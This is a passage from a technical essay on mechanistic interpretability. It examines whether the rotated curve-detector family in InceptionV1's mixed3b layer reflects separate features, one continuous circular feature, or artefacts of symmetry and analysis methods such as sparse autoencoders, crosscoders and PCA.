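The size of each component stays the same, and its phase turns by 36k degrees. For the invented activations from earlier, (0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the component c₁ has size 12.2 and phase −72 degrees. After the rotation, its size is still 12.2 but its phase is −108 degrees, so its real part, one of the new coordinates, goes from 3.8 to −3.8.

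These components are perfectly equivariant, and they are simpler than the units in one respect, since each changes independently of the others. But none of them detects a curve at a particular angle. The real part of c₁ is positive for curves facing one half of the circle and negative for those facing the other half, and c₀ is the sum of all ten activations. Similar components also appear in practice. Sun found that the first two waves around the circle of hues account for 84–88% of the energy in how activations vary with hue, a pattern that comes largely from the input and the architecture.

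A rotated family is the special case in which R is a permutation, so that each activation moves intact from one unit to another. This is a much stronger condition than equivariance, and it rules out the Fourier components. However, it still doesn't determine the features uniquely. Add to each curve detector half the activation of the detector facing the opposite way:

bⱼ = aⱼ + ½ aⱼ₊₅

The example becomes (0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 1, 4.5, 1, 0). Rotating the image still moves every number one place along, and one can recover the original activations from the new ones. But each member of the new family responds to two opposite curves. Ten of these double curve detectors would pass a test for permutation, just as ten clean ones would.

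Choosing between them requires a criterion other than symmetry. Sparsity is one candidate, and it is what a sparse autoencoder's penalty rewards. A single curve activates three of the clean detectors but six of the double ones. The architecture also gives the units a special status, because InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero separately in each unit. Permuting the activations before or after this step gives the same result. Applying the step in the Fourier coordinates would keep the 3.8 but change the −3.8 to 0, which would destroy the regular change under rotation. This is a reason to look at units first and then at other directions, since superposition can place features in directions that no single unit matches.

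Raw pixels are an even simpler counterexample. A quarter turn permutes the pixels of a square image exactly, and Schlesinger and colleagues confirmed that raw pixels then have a CKA of 1 with no network involved. A list of pixels is thus perfectly equivariant to quarter turns, even though it contains no detectors.

### Group crosscoders

Finding families automatically requires a method that extracts features and then compares them across rotations. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* combines the two steps. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that describes several sets of activations with one list of features. Gorton used one to compare rotated copies of an image, whereas other researchers had used them to compare layers or models.

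Gorton rotated each photograph to 16 orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, added their mirror images, and ran all 32 versions through InceptionV1. Gorton then chose ten positions in each photograph, favouring those with large activations in mixed3b and avoiding the edges, and tracked each position across all 32 versions. With 480 channels and 32 versions, each position yields 15,360 numbers, arranged in 32 blocks.

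The crosscoder's encoder receives only the block x₀ from the original photograph and computes the strength of each feature:

f(x₀) = ReLU(Wx₀ + c)

From these strengths, the decoder has to predict all 32 blocks:

x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x₀) dᵢ + b

Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x₀) ‖dᵢ‖

where x contains the actual activations for all 32 versions. The second term keeps most features inactive. It includes the length of dᵢ so that the crosscoder can't avoid the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the vectors longer.

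Each feature ends up with a long vector dᵢ whose blocks predict how the whole layer responds as the image turns. Two curve features with preferred angles 45 degrees apart should have nearly the same blocks, shifted by two places. Gorton therefore defined the similarity of two features as the best match over all 32 transformations:

S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ)

If g is a rotation, it shifts the blocks around the circle. If g is a reflection, it swaps the rotated blocks with the mirrored ones and reverses their direction. Neither changes the order of the 480 numbers inside each block.

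Gorton then mapped the features with UMAP, a method that places similar items close together. The features formed distinct clusters that largely matched the families researchers had described in mixed3b. One cluster, of corners and divots, ranged from angular shapes to rounded ones. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, mapped by plain cosine similarity, formed much less distinct groups.

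Comparing the blocks within a single feature's vector reveals that feature's symmetry. Gorton used this comparison to find that curve features repeat only after 360 degrees, and line features after 180. The crosscoder didn't need feature labels to produce this result, so it is a useful check on a label. But it reveals little about what the network has learned. A straight line is the same image after half a turn, so any network, trained or not, would respond to it the same way before and after the turn.

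The method also builds the symmetry into training. The decoder has to produce 32 blocks for every feature, even one that the network detects at only one angle, so a complete set of blocks is not evidence of a rotated family. The evidence has to come from separate features whose vectors match after a shift. Even then, the similarity measure ignores orientation by design and takes the best of 32 comparisons, so it should group rotated copies more effectively than plain cosine similarity, which cannot match them. The clearer clusters are therefore partly a result of the measure, and the paper reports no run on an untrained network to show how much structure appears without learning. Equivariant sparse autoencoders would need the same control.

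The paper also relies on human judgement at the end, when it compares the clusters with known families by looking at the map instead of calculating a score for agreement. A stricter version could hide the family labels, fix a rule for dividing the map into clusters, and count how many of the features that people had called curves fell into the same cluster.

In an appendix, Gorton describes an earlier approach that may be better suited to the question. It starts with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, trained without rotated copies. One records each feature's activation on every rotated and mirrored version of many photographs, then looks for another feature whose activations match after a shift. Gorton switched to crosscoders because the lists of activations become very long, and left this approach's results out of the paper. But nothing in the autoencoder's design makes it produce rotated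 copies, so a match would be better evidence that the copies exist in the layer. The neuroscientists' control would also be easy to add, by finding each feature's partner and shift on half of the photographs and measuring the match on the rest.

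## Is a family many features or one continuous feature cut into pieces?

Researchers who search for rotated copies assume that a layer contains separate features to match. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are separate channels, but the orientation of a curve is continuous, and the layer may not divide it into ten parts, or any definite number.

### Three descriptions of the same activations

Suppose a curve at angle θ appears at one position in the image, and *s* measures how clearly it appears. Three formulas could describe what the curve adds to the layer's activations:

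- Separate features: s Σ rⱼ(θ) dⱼ. The layer has one feature for each of several angles, with direction dⱼ and tuning curve rⱼ.
- One circle: s γ(θ). The layer has a single feature whose value is an angle. As the curve turns, the activations trace a closed loop γ, and each detector samples part of the loop.
- Pattern and rule: s R(θ) d. The layer has one pattern, d, and a matrix R(θ) gives the effect of rotation on the activations.

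The three formulas can produce exactly the same numbers. A sum of overlapping detectors traces a closed loop as θ changes, and so does a pattern that a matrix rotates. Recording responses to a rotating curve therefore can't distinguish the three interpretations, but they predict different results in other experiments.

| Reading | If the autoencoder has more directions | Another prediction |
|---|---|---|
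| Separate features | The number of curve directions levels off, and their angles stay put | Two curves at one position can both be active at full strength |
| One circle | The directions can cut the circle into finer arcs, at angles that depend on the autoencoder's size | Later layers respond smoothly to every angle, including those between detectors |
| Pattern and rule | An ordinary autoencoder needs a copy of the pattern for each angle, but one that includes the rule doesn't | The same R(θ) also works for lines, fur and every other pattern in the layer |

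A pattern with a rule differs from a circle mainly in that the families share one matrix, R(θ). Someone could test for this by fitting R(θ) to the curve detectors and checking whether it also predicts how the line detectors change. If each family needed its own matrix, the rule would just be another description of each family's circle.

### Why an autoencoder cuts a circle into arcs

Michaud and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on points from a circle in two dimensions, data that contain no separate features. An autoencoder with four directions divided the circle into four overlapping arcs, and autoencoders with eight and 24 directions divided it into progressively shorter ones. The loss fell slightly each time, and it could keep falling until there were dozens of directions.

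A little geometry explains why. Suppose that *n* directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around the circle, δ = 360/*n* degrees apart, and that the autoencoder rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions. A point that lies on a direction needs a total strength of 1. A point halfway between two directions needs 1/cos(δ/2), because the two partly pull against each other. With δ in radians, the average over the whole circle is

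tan(δ/2) / (δ/2)

This is 1.27 for four directions, 1.05 for eight and 1.006 for 24. The penalty is proportional to total strength, so increasing the number of directions always lowers it, but by smaller and smaller amounts. A trained autoencoder can't set its strengths quite this freely and leaves some reconstruction error, but the incentive is similar.

Autoencoders that limit the number of active directions, rather than their total strength, can still reduce their error by cutting the circle into more pieces. Rebuilding an arbitrary point on the circle exactly takes two directions. Using only the nearest one leaves a squared error of up to sin²(δ/2), where δ is the angle between neighboring directions. This maximum is 0.5 with four directions and 0.017 with 24. Fel and colleagues therefore regard the splitting of the curve family as the predictable result of applying a method that assumes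 straight lines to something curved.

So far, every point has been the same distance from the centre. When Michaud's group let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving once the autoencoder had roughly two directions per dimension, which would be four for a circle in a plane. A second type of autoencoder gave the same result.

This is probably because a direction needs a threshold to fire over a narrow arc. Suppose a direction fires when *r* cos φ > 0.966, where *r* is the point's distance from the centre and φ is its angle from the direction. At *r* = 1, it fires within 15 degrees on either side. At *r* = 2, it fires within 61 degrees, and at *r* = 0.5 it never fires. No single threshold gives a narrow arc at every distance. A threshold of zero makes the arc equally wide at every distance, but each direction then fires over half the circle, and four directions (up,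 down, left and right) are enough to rebuild every point exactly.

In mixed3b, distance from the centre corresponds to how clearly a curve is present, which varies widely in photographs. So if the curve feature were a flat circle, we would expect an autoencoder to find about four broad directions. Instead, Gorton found narrowly tuned directions, including some that fill gaps in the family. Either the layer has separate features, or the loop is not a flat circle. Michaud's group suspected that a loop winding through many dimensions might behave differently, but did not test this.

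In an autoencoder with 7,680 directions trained on mixed3b, a meaningful fraction of the directions had a neighbour pointing almost the same way, as expected if they divide a continuous feature into pieces. But some could be duplicates. Splitting a strength of 6 into 3 and 3 along two identical directions leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty does little to prevent duplicates. Rotating a drawn curve could distinguish the two cases, because duplicates would peak at the same angle, while neighbouring pieces would peak one after the other.

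### What the number of directions measures

Michaud's group also worked out how an autoencoder should divide a fixed number of directions among competing features. If the loss on a feature falls as n^(−β) when it gets *n* directions, the best number for a feature that occurs with frequency *p* is proportional to

p^(1/(1+β))

If β were 0.5 (an invented figure), a continuous feature that occurs ten times as often as another would get about 4.6 times as many directions. The size of a family in an autoencoder could therefore depend partly on how common the pattern is in the training images.

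Common features can also crowd out rare ones. In one of the group's simulations, a single continuous feature competed with a long list of ordinary features, and an autoencoder with 100 million directions learned only three million of the ordinary features. The researchers don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. That depends on how quickly the frequencies of real features fall off and on the shapes of real manifolds, and nobody has good measurements of either. They consider the early plateau with varying distances the strongest argument that real autoencoders don't behave this way.

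The number and spacing of directions are therefore poor evidence about the network. If a larger autoencoder yields forty curve directions where a smaller one yielded twenty, that does not necessarily reveal twenty more features. Even spacing would not mean much either, because the toy autoencoders divided a circle that had no preferred angles.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

An autoencoder can also represent a continuous feature without cutting it up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, say that an autoencoder captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of directions can rebuild every point on it to within a small error. The group can be no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. For orientation, the same few directions would be active for every curve, and their relative strengths would give the angle.

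They contrast this with tiling, in which each direction responds to only part of the manifold. Tiling comes in two forms. In shattering, almost entirely different directions are active in different regions, as when each arc of a circle has its own. In dilution, the sets of active directions overlap, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. For example, curves at 40 and 60 degrees might each activate a dozen directions and share seven.

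To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla's group built data from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of points from a few of these manifolds. The group then trained autoencoders with 512 directions and varied how many could be active at once. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best when the limit was about four. With a lower limit the manifolds shattered, and with a higher one they became diluted. The same data can therefore produce anything from a compact group to many partial detectors, depending on the limit the researcher chooses.

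They then studied the language model Llama 3.1 8B using five types of autoencoder. For continuous quantities such as temperature, age and years, they counted how many directions it took to rebuild the activations. Each manifold took many more directions than the number of dimensions it occupied, so none was compactly captured. They classed the results as dilution. Among the directions for years, some responded to a particular decade, while others responded to the last digit and therefore peaked every ten years.

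The pieces left a trace in the pattern of which directions fired together. Write sᵢ = 1 if direction *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. Bhalla's group fitted the model

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where hᵢ accounts for how often a direction is active and Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between two directions. Directions that jointly capture a manifold should have positive links. Directions that shatter it should have negative ones, because a curve at one angle rules out the others. In a small test with nine directions from three manifolds, these links sorted the directions correctly, but the similarity of the directions themselves did not. A similar analysis of mixed3b might reveal rotated families without anyone rotating an image.

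Bhalla's group conclude that researchers should treat geometric objects as the basic units of interpretation, which they argue would explain several known problems with sparse autoencoders. Two training runs may produce different directions because they cut the same manifold in different places. Pushing activations along one direction may have erratic effects because a straight line soon leaves a curved manifold. Labels for single directions may be misleading because each direction covers only a fragment of the manifold. These explanations are plausible, but the group offer them mainly as interpretations of earlier failures rather than results of new tests.

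A list of a layer's features can also leave out how their directions are arranged. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* considers a complete list of features that doesn't say where each direction points. Such a list would omit that some of the features form a circle, in order, as weekdays do in some language models, a case of the multi-dimensional features discussed in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). In the curve family, a list of ten preferred angles would leave out whether the layer represents 36 degrees as more similar to 72 degrees than to 216. A later layer that estimates angles from neighbouring detectors may depend on this similarity.

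### When both descriptions work

The strongest support for treating both descriptions as valid comes from a language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. They found ten features for this count, each active over a limited range, and compared them with curve detectors. They also found that the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a continuous curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions.

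Replacing the part of the activations in those six dimensions with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line, which is evidence that the model uses the curve. One component effectively rotates the curve for the current count until it lines up, at a small offset, with a second curve for the line width. This lets the component detect that the end of the line is near. The same computation can be described in terms of features, but that description involves many more pieces and connections.

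However, the same ten features appeared in autoencoder-like dictionaries of different sizes, apart from some splitting by line width. If a dictionary with more directions simply cut a continuous curve more finely, the number of features should have grown with dictionary size. This stability fits separate features better, although it could also come from variation in strength, which stopped the splitting in the toy experiment. Gurnee's group think the features divide the curve in a canonical way, so the pieces are not arbitrary even though the quantity is continuous.

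They also explain why such a curve would need six dimensions even though a count is a single number. A useful representation makes neighbouring values similar and distant values unrelated. On a flat circle, neighbouring points are very similar, but points on opposite sides are exact opposites rather than unrelated. A network could produce the right similarities if it had many dimensions to use, but with only a few, the best approximation is a curve that ripples. The ripples make nearby values easier to tell apart but add some unwanted similarity between distant ones.

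### The curve manifold in mixed3b

Gurnee et al. report that Olah predicted similar ripples and that Gorton then observed them in the curve features of InceptionV1. If the curve directions lie along a rippled loop, the toy result for a flat circle doesn't apply directly, and a larger number of narrow directions is less surprising.

Fel and colleagues looked for the loop with a block-sparse featurizer, which is designed to represent it as one feature. It works like a sparse autoencoder but groups its directions into blocks and limits the number of active blocks. An active block's coordinates can take any values, positive or negative. Their overall size shows how strongly the feature is present, and their relative values show which version of it is present. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can represent the same variation with several directions, but, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained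 Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out, its architecture has no way to group them as one feature.

On synthetic data made by summing known manifolds, a single block of a block-sparse featurizer recovered 93–97% of the variance that each manifold contributed. The best matching directions of an ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53%. The data were built to fit the block-sparse method's assumptions, so this result shows only that the method works when those assumptions hold.

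The researchers also compared the methods on DINOv3, a vision model trained without labels, by estimating how many bits each needed to describe the activations. Blocks have an advantage because identifying a block takes fewer bits than identifying each of its directions separately. Picking one of 1,000 blocks of three directions takes about 10 bits, while picking any three of 3,000 separate directions takes about 32. Blocks gave shorter descriptions overall, usually with two to four dimensions each. This favours multi-dimensional features in DINOv3, but the comparison did not measure the curve family.

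In mixed3b, Fel's group gave a block 16 dimensions and found that it stayed active for curves at every angle. They take this as evidence that the units and the autoencoder's directions are partial views of one manifold. But 16 dimensions could also hold ten separate detectors, so the block could cover every angle even if the features are separate.

They then broke down the block's response to a turning drawn curve into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on in a full turn. A flat circle would contain only the first wave. The block also contained substantial amounts of the second and third, which they describe as a previously undocumented property of the representation. To check that these were not noise, they fed the block a flat circle plus random noise of matching size, and the higher waves almost vanished.

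This check rules out noise, but not separate features. Any detector with a narrow, bell-shaped tuning curve produces higher-frequency waves, because a narrow bump can't consist of a single slow wave. If the bump has width σ (in radians), the share of the wave that repeats *k* times is proportional to exp(−k²σ²). The table compares Fel and colleagues' measurements with the shares for the bump from an earlier example, which has an invented width of 20 degrees.

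| Repeats per turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bell-shaped detectors, σ = 20° | 43% | 30% | 16% | 7% |
| Network's raw response to curves | 44% | 26% | 17% | 7% |
| Fitted block | 59% | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| Flat circle plus noise | 66% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The first two rows match closely, partly by luck, since nobody fitted the width to these data. The match still shows that a row of ordinary curve detectors would produce about the same waves. Fel's group interpret the second wave as a code for orientation that ignores which way a curve faces, and think some detectors whose responses repeat every 180 degrees use it. They may be right, but the wave would be present even if no later unit used it separately.

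The waves make the angles easier to tell apart, which is a plausible reason for the ripples. If each wave in the fitted block traces a circle in its own plane, the first three waves give two curves 36 degrees apart a cosine similarity of about 0.56, compared with 0.81 on a flat circle. The evidence for a rippled loop in mixed3b is good, but there is much less evidence about whether the network uses the loop as a whole or its ten detectors one by one.

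### One pattern and a rule for rotating it

One kind of autoencoder is designed around the pattern-and-rule reading. In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic address the problem that many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations about equally well. Symmetric data make this worse. If a network contains 32 patterns and the data include four orientations of each, an ordinary autoencoder may need 128 directions to describe them. It tends to learn mixtures that match none of the patterns if it has fewer directions, and has to separate heavily overlapping ones if it has more.

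They solve this by learning the patterns and the rotation separately. They train an autoencoder to assign the same feature strengths to an image and its rotated copies. They also fit a single matrix M to model how a quarter turn changes the activations, much as Lenc and Vedaldi did for AlexNet. They apply M twice for a half turn.

On artificial pictures of shapes, the learned matrices explained more than 97% of the variance in the transformed activations of all three networks tested. This figure alone is not strong evidence for a simple rule, because some networks barely respond to rotation. The researchers therefore also report how much variance is explained by assuming that the activations don't change at all. The last column below gives the share of the remaining variance that the matrix explains.

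| Network and images (quarter turns) | Assuming no change | Learned matrix | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, shapes | 0.176 | 0.993 | 99% |
| Fully connected network, shapes | 0.668 | 0.998 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 0.950 | 0.981 | 62% |
| Network for galaxy images | 0.908 | 0.942 | 37% |
| Network for blood cell images | 0.777 | 0.883 | 48% |

The rule works almost perfectly for two small networks trained on the shapes. For the three larger networks, it explains between about a third and two thirds of what rotation changes. The same matrix M works for different shapes, which is some evidence for a shared rule. But this isn't evidence against separate features, since ten ideal detectors that exchange activations also obey a linear rule, in which M is a permutation matrix.

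Erdogan and Lucic tested their autoencoders on artificial 16-dimensional activations built from between eight and 32 known patterns. As the patterns became more crowded, the equivariant autoencoders matched them better than ordinary autoencoders and group crosscoders did, despite reconstructing the activations less accurately. Reconstruction alone is therefore a poor way to judge a set of features, because an autoencoder can lower its error with directions that correspond to nothing in the data. But Erdogan and Lucic generated the activations from patterns and a rotation matrix, so the test favoured a method designed to find both.

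They also trained simple classifiers on the features from the real networks, and the equivariant autoencoders again did best. The correct label for a galaxy or blood cell stays the same when the image is rotated, so features that ignore rotation have an advantage. Better classification is therefore weak evidence that the network itself separates a pattern from its angle.

The method also has difficulty with curves, because it treats the original photograph as the standard version and its rotated copies as variations. Ordinary photographs contain curves at every angle, so a curve that opens upwards in one photograph may match a rotated copy of a curve from another. The autoencoder would have to give both curves the same feature strengths but rebuild them at different standard angles. To avoid this, it would need to compute and store each curve's angle. The pattern and rule together would then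 be very close to a single circular feature, with the matrix specifying how to move around the circle.

### Which parts are genuine?

The ten curve units existed before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on mixed3b, so the autoencoder's penalty can't have created them. This counts against the suggestion that the family is an artefact of sparse autoencoders. *Curve Detectors* also stresses that InceptionV1 had no explicit incentive to form meaningful units.

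The reply works for the ten units but doesn't extend to the directions that fill the gaps between them, and it doesn't show that the network has ten curve features. Training can also lead a network to divide a continuous quantity into pieces. Fel's group cite a theoretical result that detectors for small regions are the best solution for some networks trained to preserve similarities. If something like this happened in InceptionV1, the pieces would be real parts of its mechanism, but their number might depend on chance events in training or on how many channels the layer had available.

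What counts as a genuine feature depends on whether the family is many features or one. If the features are separate, each needs its own evidence, and it makes sense to ask how many there are. Silencing one should mainly affect how later layers respond to curves near its angle. If the family is one continuous circle, the genuine feature is curve orientation as a whole. Finding a new direction at 50 degrees is then evidence that the circle includes 50 degrees, not that the network has another feature.

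The evidence probably best supports the view that mixed3b represents curve orientation as one circle, using ten unevenly spaced units. The experiment most likely to change this view would be modeled on the one on character counts. Researchers could edit the activations so that a curve appears to lie at an angle between two units, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the circle and spiral detectors in later layers respond smoothly. If the detectors responded only when the edited angle matched one of the ten units, the separate-features reading would be much more plausible.

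Until then, there is no strong reason to discard either description. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of work by Bhalla's group at the interpretability company Goodfire, still recommends single directions as a useful tool for people who keep their limits in mind. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe any such method as a hypothesis about how a network's representations are structured, and they doubt that blocks will be the right choice everywhere.

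The pattern-and-rule reading has the least support in mixed3b. On this reading, the template and the matrix are genuine and the ten detectors follow from them. But the family is too irregular for a single exact rule to generate it. An approximate rule might still be real if the same matrix also predicted how the layer's line, fur and boundary detectors change, including those in families not used to fit it.

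## Could a rotated family arise without a real feature behind it?

Symmetry alone might have produced the rotated family in mixed3b, whether the layer has ten curve features or one circular feature. The symmetry could come from training, because photographs contain arcs at every angle, or from the method of analysis. These are two versions of the by-product hypothesis, and they need different replies. In the earlier Bayesian comparison, finding a rotated family did not weaken this hypothesis.

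### Rotating the best solution gives another one

The objection has a short derivation. Let *w* stand for all of a network's weights and f_w(x) for its output on an image *x* with label *y*. Training tries to minimise the average loss

L(w) = average of ℓ(f_w(x), y)

where ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. Let *g* be a rotation, and let *gw* be the same network with all its filters rotated by *g*. The rotated network treats a rotated image as the original network treated the original image:

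f_gw(gx) = f_w(x)

Now suppose that the data look the same after rotation, so that *gx* turns up with the label *y* as often as *x* does. Averaging over the rotated images is then the same as averaging over the originals, and

L(gw) = average of ℓ(f_gw(gx), y) = average of ℓ(f_w(x), y) = L(w)

If *w* is a best solution, so is every rotated version of it. The derivation doesn't depend on what the filters detect, so it applies to accidental mixtures as well as to curve detectors. It also applies to analysis methods such as sparse autoencoders, which are trained on activations instead of images, if rotating the images changes the activations in a way that preserves lengths and angles.

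InceptionV1 meets these conditions only roughly, since most photographs have a right way up. The architecture also has to allow the rotated weights. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) gives an example of a filter grid with a lopsided outline, which rotated filters no longer fit. InceptionV1's square grids allow quarter turns exactly and other angles approximately.

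Even where the conditions hold, the derivation doesn't show that any single network contains a rotated family. Ten equally good networks might have one arc detector each, all at different angles. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) studied networks that start from different random weights and train on every rotated copy of every image. They proved that for extremely wide networks, the average of all the outputs is exactly equivariant, although the individual networks are not. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* extends this to networks of ordinary width. If the random starting weights favour no orientation, the trained networks as a group favour none either, but most individual networks still favour some orientations.

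Both theorems hold throughout training, including at the start. An average of untrained networks is already equivariant, so equivariance in an average is not evidence that the networks have learned anything.

A single network that starts out symmetric can stay symmetric throughout training. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a result of this kind for two-layer ReLU networks, in which symmetric training data preserve symmetry in the weights. But an ordinary random start isn't exactly symmetric, so something else has to produce the rotated copies within the same network.

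### Why one network usually gets the whole family

The need to handle every input can favor a rotated family. Suppose each image contains one arc, at one of four equally common angles a quarter turn apart. A layer has four units, each able to detect the arc at one angle, and the loss is the share of arcs that no unit detects. If all four units detect the same angle, the loss is 75%. If each unit is assigned an angle at random, the loss averages (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. The loss is zero only if the layer has one unit for each angle.

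Rotating that layer only reorders its four detectors, so this best solution contains the whole family. With only three units, there would be four equally good solutions, each missing the detector for a different angle.

Random initialisation also makes a full circle of detectors less surprising in a wide layer. If the channels' starting weights favour no angle, roughly equal numbers of channels will start out slightly tuned to each angle. Training on symmetric data then changes them all in the same way, apart from the rotation. The layer is a bit like Gerken and Kessel's ensemble, with units in place of networks. This is only a rough argument, because units in a layer also affect what their neighbours learn.

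However, something has to reward the layer for covering all the angles. A method that reconstructs its input is rewarded for capturing any common pattern, but a classifier is rewarded only for patterns that help it tell classes apart. So a complete set of arc detectors in a classifier suggests that arcs at all those angles were useful at some point in training, while in a reconstruction method it suggests only that they were common. This is the main reason to treat the two versions of the objection differently.

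Training on rotated images should show how much the symmetry of the data matters. Bruintjes and colleagues found that rotating handwritten digits made little difference to early and middle layers. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8, since an upright 8, for instance, looks much like an upside-down one and would have added some rotation to the upright data. But the remaining digits still contain strokes in many directions, so the upright images may already have been nearly symmetric at the scale of an early filter. The finding may therefore count less against the objection than it seems to.

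Networks seem to depend on having seen the relevant angles in training. Perin (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, analysed classifiers that see some classes at every rotation and others at only some rotations. They can classify the missing rotations correctly when the classes are distinct enough and the rotations are close enough together. But Perin concludes that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into the architecture. If that is right, the curve family probably reflects the angles of curves in ImageNet rather than a general rule about rotation.

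### A family from four positions on a ring

Principal component analysis (PCA) shows how easily an analysis method can produce a family. PCA finds the direction along which data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. It uses only the correlations between pairs of measurements.

Take four positions on a ring, with one measurement at each. Every measurement has a variance of 1. Neighbours have a correlation of 0.5, and positions opposite each other have a correlation of 0.2. The table of correlations is then

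| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **2** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **3** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **4** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

A principal component is a list of four numbers that this table only stretches. To test (1, 0, −1, 0), multiply each row by it and add up. The first row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the second gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the other two give −0.8 and 0. The result is 0.8 times the original list, so the list is a component with a variance of 0.8. The same calculation gives all four:

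| Component | Variance |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

The middle two lists, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), are shifted copies of each other. Moving every entry of the first one place to the right gives the second, and another step gives the first with its signs reversed. If these two lists and their negatives were used as detectors, the four detectors would respond most strongly at four evenly spaced positions.

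Because the two variances are equal, the software can return other pairs from the same plane, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, 1, 1, −1). The two vectors are still shifted copies of each other, because every possible pair has the form (c, s, −c, −s) and (−s, c, s, −c), apart from overall size and sign.

Any process with these correlations gives this "family", and very different processes can have them. One is blurred noise. Each of the four positions gets an independent random number, and its value is the sum of 0.93 of that number, 0.26 of each neighbour's and 0.035 of the opposite position's. Another produces a definite object, a blob with the profile (1.86, 0.52, 0.07, 0.52) that lands at a random position and is light or dark with equal probability. Both have the correlations in the first table, to within rounding.

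In the second world there is a real family of features, a blob at each of four positions. PCA misses it and returns the same tidy family of waves as in the world with no features.

Pairwise correlations aren't enough to tell the two worlds apart. *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) found that networks with no built-in convolution learned small local filters, repeated at different positions, from data with local structure beyond pairwise correlations. The blob world has such structure, but blurred noise doesn't if its random numbers follow a bell curve. As a control, one could give a network images with the same pairwise correlations as photographs but no edges or objects.

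Neuroscientists have faced the same problem. Shinn warned in 2023 that PCA can produce wave-like components, or phantom oscillations, from data that contain no oscillation. Dyer and Kording's commentary *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023) pointed out that methods like PCA optimise particular statistical properties, which may not match the explanation that looks most natural. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), an interpretability study of networks trained on nuclear physics, lists three causes of phantom oscillations: noise, smoothness across time or space, and small shifts between observations. In phantom oscillations, slower waves explain more of the variance, as in the ring example, where the components that go through zero, one and two cycles have variances of 2.2, 0.8 and 0.2.

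That ordering helps identify the artefact. *From Neurons to Neutrons* reports a split between even and odd proton numbers in the first two components of its network's representation. An even-odd split is the fastest possible wave, so it would have come last if the components had resulted from smoothness alone. Its early appearance is decent evidence that the network had learned something about nuclei.

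### Oriented filters from noise

Learning can also produce oriented detectors from noise. Linsker (1986), in *From basic network principles to neural architecture*, simulated several layers of cells that learn by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the connection between two cells when they tend to be active together. Linsker specified no preferred orientation at any stage, yet cells selective for orientation emerged, even without input from the environment. *Can Simple Cells Learn Curves?*, which tested a Hebbian model on edges, bars and arcs, describes Linsker's input as noise.

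The ring example helps explain this. Cells that draw on overlapping parts of the layer below have correlated activity even if the lowest layer produces only noise, so the overlap has the same effect as the blurring. *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity*, which solves the equations of Linsker's network, notes that the network is also radially symmetric. In such a system, turning any solution that varies with angle by part of a cycle gives another solution, just as (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (0, 1, 0, −1). Mixtures of the two are equally good solutions, so different cells can settle at different angles.

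In *A Proto-Architecture for Innate Directionally Selective Visual Maps*, Adams and Harris (2014) found that wiring alone was enough to produce an orderly map of direction preferences in a simple model of visual cortex, before any training or spontaneous activity.

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, make a similar case for modern image networks. The usual explanation for striped, oriented filters is that photographs are full of oriented edges. They offer an explanation from the mathematics of convolution instead. If the input is a regular wave, convolving it with any filter *h* gives back the same wave multiplied by a constant:

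∫ e^(iu·(x−a)) h(a) da = e^(iu·x) ∫ e^(−iu·a) h(a) da

Waves are therefore natural building blocks for convolution, whatever the images contain. A wave goes on forever, but a filter has to fit in a small grid. Multiplying the wave by a window that fades with distance from its centre gives a small striped patch. The wave can have any direction *u*, so the patches can be at any angle.

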